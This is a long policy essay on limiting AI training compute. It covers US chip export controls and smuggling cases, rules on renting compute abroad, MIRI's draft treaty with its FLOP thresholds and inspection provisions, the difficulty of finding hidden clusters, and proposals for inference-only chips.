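Nvidia made the H20. By widely reported figures, it performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a chip of about 814 square millimetres:

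TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20 was therefore about 1% below the limit of 2,400. At that TPP the relevant density limit was 3.2, which it also met.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Needed a licence from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free of the limits until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Free of the limits until October 2023 |
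| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free of the limits until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

The second set of limits restricted training more than the first. An H20 has only 15% of an H100's computing speed, so 10,000 of them would need about 174 days for the 9 × 10^24 FLOP run that 10,000 H100s finish in 26. But TPP does not measure memory performance. The H20 reads its memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the original H100, and a chip that generates text spends much of its time reading parameters from memory. The H20 therefore worked well for inference and for the later training that relies on generated attempts, so limits intended to restrict training failed to cover a growing part of it.

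BIS seems to have expected something like this. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes a "grey zone" of chips that stay under the limits but "contravene the original intention of the rule". These chips may require advance notice to the government and could face restrictions later. BIS had in effect added a judgment about intention to its numerical limits, so a designer could not tell from a chip's total processing performance (TPP) alone whether it would remain freely exportable.

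### From refusal to licences

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 and any chip with similar memory or interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). That summer the Trump administration agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it went further and agreed to sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, for a 25% fee, according to the legal news service JD Supra.

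The resulting rule, which BIS published in January 2026, replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a hardware vendor's analysis, works out the H200's score:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

The H200's memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it passes both tests comfortably. AMD's MI325X has a total processing performance of about 20,800, only 1% below the limit. Both chips already existed and BIS named them in the rule, so in this case the government appears to have chosen the limits to fit them.

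The new rule also requires officials to check several conditions beyond a chip's specifications, as listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). A seller must show that exports will not reduce supply to American customers and that shipments to China stay below half of its American volume. Buyers must have their own screening procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

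By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. A cluster of 75,000 running at 40% of its maximum speed would perform 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s and reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 39 days. One approved buyer could therefore lawfully import enough chips for a training run that California treats as frontier-scale.

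Few of these chips have clearly reached mainland China, mostly because Beijing discouraged companies from buying them. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of the H200 and related chips for the quarter to 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Reuters, cited by Financial Express, put the number of H200s waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000. Dividing the reported sales by that number gives about $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of the usual price, so either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as sales or the count is too high.

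### Smuggling

Nobody knows how many restricted chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers relied on public reports and had to allow for unreported shipments. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after the H20 restriction of April 2025. At $30,000 to $60,000 a chip, servers included, that would be 17,000 to 33,000 chips in a quarter, which is roughly consistent with the think tank's median of 140,000 a year.

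Recent prosecutions suggest that individual smuggling schemes can be very large. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a senior vice president, in a case involving $2.5 billion of orders. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers went to China (WTOP News, *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*, 2026). Super Micro was not charged and said the alleged conduct broke its policies. In October the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company in a case involving a further $300 million of servers (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). An earlier case involved only hundreds of chips (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, 2025).

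*Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a failed order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million in total, in which the chip manufacturer could not confirm that the stated customer in Thailand was genuine. At that order's average price of about $227,000 per server, and with the usual eight chips in each, the $510 million in the Super Micro case would have bought about 18,000 chips. If they were H100s, they could finish the 9 × 10^24 FLOP run in two weeks.

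Legal enforcement is far slower. The buyer in the failed purchase placed his order in October 2023, and the arrests came in March 2026. The Super Micro shipments date from 2024 and 2025. Prosecution may deter future smugglers, but it does not bring back the chips or undo any training already done on them. BIS also has few people to find diverted chips before prosecutors get involved. In 2025, it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Nvidia nonetheless calls enforcement "rigorous and effective" and says it provides no service or support for diverted systems.

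### Renting instead of importing

A Chinese company can also rent computing power from a data centre in another country, without any chip entering China. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He also pointed to about three gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in Malaysia, much of it for Chinese companies. Such renting was generally legal. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, because the provider sends no chip, software or technology to the customer.

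The Biden administration responded with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide and given most countries a limited allocation of chips. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed the rule on 19 November 2026 with BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which is now the main law on rented computing.

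The new rule requires a licence for chips that the seller knows will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million:

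12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A customer with that many chips would need more than 11 months to complete the 9 × 10^24 FLOP run. The threshold is over a hundred times lower than the one in Biden's 2023 order on reporting large clusters. The lower threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one. A customer might still rent just under the limit from several unconnected providers, although training across them would be slower and harder.

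The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of shops and social networks. These systems run on the same chips as language models, so this exemption also depends on purpose. An inspector also has to establish who owns the customer. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned American companies had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. The rule now also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies whose ultimate parent is American. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

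The rule is in force but could face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public can comment until January 2027.

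### What a total export ban would have changed

A ban on all exports of AI chips to China would have prevented lawful sales of the A800, H800 and H20. Nvidia redesigned its products because it could sell billions of dollars' worth of slightly weaker chips in China, and a total ban would have removed that incentive. The government would still have had to define an AI chip. The 2023 rule left some high-end gaming chips outside its controls, and these can also train and run models. A total ban would therefore have moved the limit down to much weaker hardware, where companies have less to gain from designing chips just below it.

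A total ban would have done much less about smuggling. Smugglers mainly moved the most powerful chips, and the presumption of refusal was already close to a ban on those. A total ban might even have increased demand for them by removing the legal alternative. The Financial Times figure is consistent with this, since it comes from the months after the H20 restriction, but many of the smuggled chips were far more powerful than an H20, so buyers may have wanted them anyway.

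A ban would have made smuggled chips easier to identify. If no sale is legal, any new Nvidia data-centre chip in China is evidence of a breach, like the single gas shell in Schelling's example. With licensed H200s in the country, an investigator has to show that a particular chip did not come through a licensed sale. Even under a ban, chips that China had already imported legally would have made breaches harder to identify for years. Chinese companies would also have kept renting chips abroad, unless the ban covered rental services there or chip exports to every country where they could rent.

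DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. This evidence suggests that the controls made training scarcer and more expensive in China, but DeepSeek's V3 model shows that they did not stop it.

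Critics disagree about what went wrong. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that the controls gave the Chinese market to local competitors. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials allowed H200 sales partly because they feared that strict limits were speeding up Chinese chipmaking. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* instead attributes the decision to Nvidia's lobbying and objects that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20 (the ratio is 6.7 by TPP). Huang's objection would be stronger against a total ban, which would leave Chinese companies with no legal foreign supplier without limiting the chips they make themselves.

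## A draft treaty banning training above 10^24 FLOP

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty that would limit AI training everywhere, beginning with the United States and China, whereas export controls limit only the chips that one country can buy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the treaty's fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues fear that superintelligence built with current methods would lead to human extinction, and they want to delay it until someone can build it safely, which may take decades. They accept that the political will for the treaty does not exist today.

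### What the treaty would forbid

The parties would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This promise has the defect the corporate lawyer found in outcome-based bans, because conclusive proof would come too late. Scher and colleagues therefore have the parties presume that a developer who exceeds the treaty's training limits without authorisation meant to build superintelligence, so an inspector has to establish only the size of the run.

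The main limit, or strict threshold, is 10^24 FLOP. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on about 16.7 trillion tokens would reach this limit and cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. DeepSeek's V3 training run would have passed the limit after about 18 days, less than a third of the way through.

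By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using them, because many are public and can't be recalled. But the treaty would count any further training of an existing model as post-training, which it limits to 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train in total. If a fifth of that went to post-training, as one estimate suggests, that stage alone used eight times the limit.

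A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute to a new international office, the Coalition Technical Body. Nobody would have to report a smaller run. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, so a new method in a declared run would be evidence of illegal research. The office could examine the model during training and halt the run if the model's abilities looked worrying. If 10^24 FLOP costs a million dollars, 10^22 costs about $10,000, so many university projects would need on-site approval from both countries' inspectors.

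The draft does not specify whether successive runs on one model add up to a single total, as they do under California's law. Negotiators would have to settle this. Otherwise a developer could apply to train the same model several times, using 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time, although the inspectors could refuse.

The technical body could also grant exemptions for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, allowing supervised training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Either the US or China could veto an exemption. Exemptions based on purpose would be somewhat easier to police under this treaty than under most rules, because inspectors would see the code and data before the run began, but they would still have to judge whether a large medical model was also a general-purpose one.

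These limits would be hard to enforce if anyone could run thousands of chips unobserved. Governments would have to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were running. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, and most large data centres would stay where they are. Each government would have 120 days to find and register its clusters. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved chips.

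The limit of 16 H100s applies to memory as well as speed. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. An H200 computes no faster than an H100 but has 141 gigabytes, so a laboratory could keep at most nine H200s outside a declared facility. Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to make it harder to train one model across many small groups of chips.

The treaty would also restrict research on methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, on methods for training outside monitored facilities, and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. The compute limits are numerical, but applying the research restrictions would require judging whether a method would "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" computing needs.

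Scher and colleagues would enforce the research limits by interviewing researchers, placing auditors in high-risk organisations and tracking where former AI researchers work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which seems few enough to monitor, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. They concede that an unconventional project might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. In the United States, the research limits would probably also be challenged in court. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it is created, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech. It might have done so in 1979 if the government had not dropped its case against a magazine.

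### Inspections and responses to a breach

A government that suspects a breach could demand an explanation, and the other country would have to provide one within five days. The government could also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year.

The treaty's weak point is that the United States and China could each block challenge inspections on their own territory. They would be the Executive Council's only initial members, and it would act only by consensus. The council would have to approve every challenge inspection and every formal finding of a breach, and the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion. The procedure would therefore work well against a third country but badly between the two powers that train most frontier models. If one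 refused an inspection, the other could still draw its own conclusions. Both would also run their own intelligence operations and keep inspectors in each other's declared facilities.

If the Council found a breach, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. The draft also explicitly allows a party to act alone if there is credible evidence that anyone is working towards superintelligence, a right that similar agreements often leave implicit. The party would normally begin with sanctions, frozen assets or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it could sabotage the facility through a cyberattack or bomb it. It would have to explain itself publicly, name its targets and stop once the activity stopped, and the other parties would agree in advance not to treat the attack as aggression.

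Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas the two main parties to this treaty together have thousands, so a threat by either to bomb the other's data centres would be much less credible. Enforcement between them would probably depend on sanctions, sabotage and each side's fear that if it resumed training, the other would too.

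A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters, and it could still face attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond those of earlier treaties. They also acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

### How fast chips would reach the limits

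Suppose that each H100 could perform 10^15 FLOP/s and runs at 50% of that. The time to reach a limit is then

time in seconds = limit ÷ (number of chips × 5 × 10^14)

Sixteen chips together perform 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so they reach the monitored threshold in

10^22 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^6 seconds, or about two weeks

The strict threshold is a hundred times higher and takes them about four years.

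| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 days | 4 years | 400 years |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 230 days | 63 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | 230 days |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 23 days |

Scher and colleagues estimate half these times, so 16 chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Their estimates are shorter because they assume that developers train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. The treaty would count each 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer that used them would reach the limits in half the time.

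The chip limit supports the training limit quite well, because the owner of the largest legal unmonitored cluster would have to run it continuously for years to violate the training ban. However, a government with 10,000 hidden chips could violate it in 2.3 days, less than half the time the treaty would give it to answer a query about them.

Governments could still have time to stop a violation, because Scher and colleagues put the limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, partly to leave a margin. If the danger began at 10^26 FLOP, those 10,000 chips would need about 230 days to reach it, giving other governments more than seven months to find and stop the run. If the legal limit were 10^26, a developer could lawfully complete almost all of the dangerous run.

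Some readers thought a limit of 16 chips was far too strict. One calculated in an online discussion that a cluster of that size would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of the time, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and had not caused a catastrophe. The reader arrived at a limit of about 64 H100s, so that frontier training on an unmonitored cluster would take about 50 years even if methods improved tenfold. A member of the team behind the draft replied that the treaty caps training at 10^24 FLOP, 500 times less than those runs used, which explains most of the difference.

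The tenfold allowance also looks too small for 50 years, since methods improve tenfold in about two years at the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues use. So 16 chips seems a reasonable limit for anyone who accepts the limit on training, though MIRI concedes that a limit of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

### Where other proposals draw the line

Other proposals would permit much larger runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for verifying international AI agreements. Four of them, including MIRI's draft, set a level of compute above which training would be illegal. The other three are a plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, one by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and colleagues, and one by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The last column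 of the table below assumes the same speed per chip as before.

| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Training forbidden above | H100s needed to reach the ban in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 230 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 FLOP | 2,300 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 230,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 230,000 |

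Miotti would also cap processing speed at 10^19 FLOP/s, and Aguirre would cap it at 10^20 FLOP/s. If Miotti's speed limit applies to training clusters, it would matter more than his limit on total compute. A cluster at that limit, about 10,000 H100s, would need more than six years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

The levels differ mainly because the plans have different aims. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would have allowed a run twice as large as the biggest of late 2025, and would stop only larger runs after that. In Chapter 8 of his essay against building AGI, Aguirre (2025) separates developments that governments must prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from powerful general systems that they must manage. He wants the prohibitions to be as clear as possible and accepts that managing permitted systems will involve many grey areas. On the essay's website, Keep The Future Human, he describes an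 international agency that would agree the computing limits with member states, which would then give the limits legal force.

MIRI would rather keep new models below the present frontier, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Developers' "scaling laws" predict a statistical measure of a larger model's error, which is hard to translate into practical abilities, and they assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI therefore describes its limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence. It recognises that higher limits are easier to monitor, since 100,000 chips are far more noticeable than 1,000, but gives this little weight.

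### Finding hidden chips

Any of these limits works only if inspectors know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping known facilities from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go to known facilities, and finding existing undeclared chips. They then ask whether each task remains feasible as the compute needed for a violation falls.

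They think the first two do. Inspectors in a known facility can monitor each chip and, as a last resort, cut the power. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so tracking new ones is realistic, and production could stop if tracking failed. The third task gets much harder at lower limits, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are many of them.

Satellites can reliably find facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The 10-megawatt figure comes from an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which found every facility above that level in its sample and missed every one below. Electricity records help too, but the number of candidates rises steeply as facilities get smaller. By one 2023 estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about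 100 H100s. Twenty challenge inspections a year would cover only a small fraction of these sites.

More of the world's frontier AI chips have a known owner than a known location. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to their owners. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips, though it drew on public sources and did not look for small sites.

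Hidden capacity is at most roughly a million chips, which would be hard to keep in one place because they would draw about a gigawatt. But 10,000 chips, only 1% of that number, could violate MIRI's ban in 2.3 days. A government relying on satellites alone could not enforce a ban at 10^24 FLOP, though it could enforce one at 10^27 fairly well, because a cluster too small for satellites to find would need more than six years to reach that limit. Enforcing MIRI's limit therefore depends on sales records, informants and intelligence services, all of which provide less evidence about small sites.

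Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge several limits to their work. The 10,000-chip figure rests on a single study with public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a state that tried to hide a facility might be able to conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The analysis covers only specialised AI chips, not consumer hardware. It also leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what anyone would do after finding a violation.

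Scher and colleagues similarly expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 to probably be fairly easy. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and think the search could become quite difficult below 100. In their schedule, authorities register clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth, and take two years to register the rest. The treaty's deadline is 120 days, so on their estimates an honest government could be in breach for well over a year because it had not yet found every small cluster in its territory.

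The chip limit makes a breach easier to prove. If an inspector found 200 undeclared H100s in a warehouse, the cluster itself would breach the treaty, whatever it had computed. Under a ban on training alone, the owner could claim that the chips served customers, and the inspector would have to disprove it.

### Why the limit has to fall

Scher and colleagues use an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. To keep the same capabilities out of reach after t years, the treaty's limit would have to be

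10^24 ÷ 3^t FLOP

The training limit would have to fall to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two. After a little over four years it would reach 10^22, below which the draft requires no reporting. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall just as quickly, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and one after two and a half. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would exceed that limit. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

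Progress may be faster than threefold a year. MIRI says more recent data suggest a rate well above that, but it does not give a number. If the true rate were tenfold a year, the limit would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP after two years, and a single H100 would be too many after about 14 months. Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors could adapt to a steady trend but might get no warning of a jump.

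Hidden chips would matter more each year for the same reason, even if inspectors kept new ones out of hidden facilities. AI chips typically last only a few years, but the undeclared stock would have to shrink by two-thirds every year to cancel out threefold progress, and chips do not wear out that fast.

The draft restricts research because better training methods would require a lower compute limit. The compute limit is easy to define and fairly easy to check, but it would last only as long as the research limits held, and those are vague and much harder to check. A comprehensive ban on training would also depend on the research limits, because somebody would still have to distinguish AI training from other computation on ordinary machines.

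The draft allows the head of the technical body to lower the thresholds at once in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to keep them lower. At threefold progress they would face this decision roughly every year, and each cut would make more equipment illegal and give inspectors more sites to visit. Another reader of the draft argued that a treaty should not depend on limits that nobody could enforce. If 10^20 FLOP were enough for superintelligence, a single H100 could do the training in a day or two.

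### Training spread over several sites

Decentralised training divides a run among several data centres. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 essay, argues that this could undermine rules that apply only to facilities above a certain size, since a developer could stay below the limit at each one. The essay also points out that nearly everyone in the field has a reason to work on decentralised training. Large companies struggle to get enough electricity in one place, universities would like to pool their small clusters, and Chinese developers need to make the most of scarce chips.

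The essay describes training on millions of home computers as unlikely. It leaves open how many sites a developer could use, how far apart they could be, and whether different kinds of chips would work together. The delay in sending data over long distances remains an obstacle.

Decentralised training changes the evidence inspectors need but not what counts as a breach, because a run of 10^24 FLOP has the same total wherever the chips are. The size of a building no longer limits the size of the run, so inspectors need to know who controls the chips and how they are connected, which satellites can't show. In response, the draft treaty counts chips that work together as one cluster even if they are in different places, applies the memory limit to small groups of chips, and restricts research on decentralised methods that would work outside monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten list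 training over slow connections as one of the trends that make any given limit harder to maintain. A limit of 10^27 FLOP is harder to evade this way, because a developer would have to coordinate many sites to reach it.

### The claim that nobody could detect a breach

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. John Villasenor replied in Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* that a government could not enforce such a pause. He expected enforcement to rely on companies and universities certifying their own compliance, and saw no easy way to list who had to certify. He thought a violation would be "nearly impossible to detect" unless a whistleblower came forward. Unlike nuclear materials, data and computing power are easy to get and have many legitimate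 uses.

The contrast with nuclear materials now looks weak on scarcity. Aguirre instead likens large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, describing both as scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He adds that chips, unlike uranium, can contain security features, such as a lock that stops them from connecting to unapproved chips. Epoch's ownership data also provide part of the list of companies that Villasenor thought would be hard to compile.

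Villasenor was too pessimistic about detecting the largest runs, but the moratorium he was discussing had a fairly low limit. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, according to MIRI, and about 2,300 H100s could reach that figure in 100 days. A site that size would be far too small for satellites to find reliably, so a government could have hidden a violation from them, though it would have had more trouble hiding the purchase of the chips. Villasenor's exception for whistleblowers also matters, because a secret project on this scale would need staff who kept quiet, and the draft treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum.

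His point about legitimate uses is harder to answer, because finding chips does not show what they are computing. The draft makes undeclared clusters illegal whatever they compute, so inspectors would not need to know. If a cluster is declared, they would have to check the computation.

Villasenor also asked which measure of size a moratorium would use, who would take the measurements, and whether it would cover research that made small systems more powerful. MIRI's draft has an answer to each question, but the answers include joint American and Chinese approval of $10,000 training runs and government interviews with researchers. Villasenor was discussing a national moratorium, which he said would have no force abroad and would face an immediate challenge in American courts. A treaty could extend the limits abroad if enough countries joined, but MIRI's draft would be more open to legal challenge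 because it restricts research and publication as well as training.

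## Proposals to stop making chips that can train AI

MIRI's draft treaty would leave most of the world's AI chips running in declared facilities, where inspectors would have to keep checking what the chips compute. David Krueger thinks such checks are likely to fail. In his newsletter essay *Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, he argues that governments should remove the chips and the means of making them. Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a non-profit that warns the public about AI.

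### Why stopping might be easier

Krueger uses "stopping AI" to mean a treaty that dismantles the supply chain for AI chips. He claims that this treaty would reduce the risk to an acceptable level more easily than one that lets the United States and China keep developing AI in authorised ways. He leaves aside how hard it would be to persuade governments to sign either one.

Both treaties require governments to know where the chips are, which Krueger admits would be a problem even if production stopped. The problem gets worse if factories keep making chips, because a country could divert a few shipments or build a secret factory. If the United States really lost a shipment, China would have to take its word for that, or the agreement might collapse.

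The parties would also have to separate permitted computations from forbidden ones. The simplest way is a fixed list of existing models that people may run but not train further. Krueger regards this as a form of stopping but isn't sure it goes far enough, since people can use a finished model to automate research or build better tools for it. Governments could restrict which questions people ask the model, but a user could split a forbidden task into several harmless-looking questions.

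If the list can grow, the parties must agree that each new model is safe. Krueger points out that no set of tests can show that an AI system won't "go rogue", and that developers can design a system to pass particular tests. Each government would also prefer tests that favour its own models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* raises a similar concern about rules within one country. It describes a risk-based approach as ideal if a government implements it well, but less robust to malice or incompetence because risk assessment is subjective.

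Krueger's last point is about breakout time, which is how long a government would need to resume forbidden AI work after leaving the treaty. A government that still has its chips can start training at once. A new model might take months, but fine-tuning an existing one might take days, and using one in a forbidden way might take seconds. A government without chips or factories would have to rebuild the supply chain first, which Krueger thinks would give the others years to negotiate.

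The breakout argument is the strongest of these. The argument about standards applies to licences and safety tests, but much less to a plain compute cap, because an inspector can measure how much compute a run uses without deciding whether the model is safe.

One reader argued in a comment on the essay that mandatory safety testing keeps development in the hands of commercial companies whose results others can see, while a pause would leave it to rogue actors and secret projects. The reader also thought the two governments were much more likely to agree on safety standards than on ending advanced chipmaking.

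Another reader objected in an online discussion that a regime can be harder to enforce and still be better overall. Krueger ends his essay with a list of coherent positions, which omits the view that stopping is too hard, so governments should regulate AI some other way. Somebody could accept everything he says about enforcement and still hold that view, either because AI brings benefits or because a ban is unlikely to be adopted. To take invented numbers, a ban that would remove 90% of the risk but has a 5% chance of adoption removes 4.5% of the risk on average, while regulation that would remove 30% and has a 50% chance of adoption removes 15%.

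Krueger replied that his comparison assumes a policy can be put in place by magic, but that people's behavior afterward cannot be controlled. The comparison is fair on that assumption, but it only shows which policy is easier to enforce. A third reader thought dismantling the whole supply chain was nearly impossible and feared it would do lasting damage to technological progress.

### Chips that only run finished models

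A later proposal would avoid some of that damage. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Krueger, published a working paper on what they call a "hardwired pause". William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, both at Berkeley, led the group. The researchers assume that world leaders would prefer to pause if they could be confident that others were pausing too, or that they would detect cheating in reasonable time. They ask whether a pause of at least a decade would then be feasible (quoted in Weinberg, 2026, *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?*) and conclude that it would.

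Under their plan, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Governments would then phase out most or all of the older chips. Holliday told Nautilus that the new chips would restrict some operations needed for training, and that designers could make them run only approved models.

Inference needs only 2N of the 6N operations per token in the training formula, the ones that run forward through the model. Training also needs the other 4N, which run backward, and then has to update every parameter, so a chip that can't change the parameters it holds can't train that model. The chips in a training cluster also have to exchange these updates constantly.

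The most thorough way to make a chip that cannot train AI is to build a model's parameters into its circuits. A start-up called Taalas already makes such a chip, the HC1, which holds Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. According to the newsletter article *Hardwired*, Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times as many as an H200, but nobody had published independent tests when the article appeared. The chip is fast because it doesn't have to fetch parameters from memory. Liu and colleagues (2025), who propose a similar design, say that fetching parameters consumes most of the power in current systems.

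Today few companies would want a chip that can run only one model, because a better model appears within months. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue in Mint that a pause would make these chips more attractive, since the models would stop changing. The HC1 is still far from running a frontier model. It fits 8 billion parameters on a chip of 815 square millimetres, so a trillion-parameter model would need 125 chips, though newer manufacturing methods could reduce that number.

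Even the HC1 isn't completely fixed, because it has some rewritable memory for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that adjust a model's behaviour. Somebody could train an adapter on a few ordinary chips and load it onto the HC1, so a strict pause would have to forbid adapters or approve each one. Developers would have a legitimate reason to want adapters, because without them they could correct a flaw in the model only by replacing the chip.

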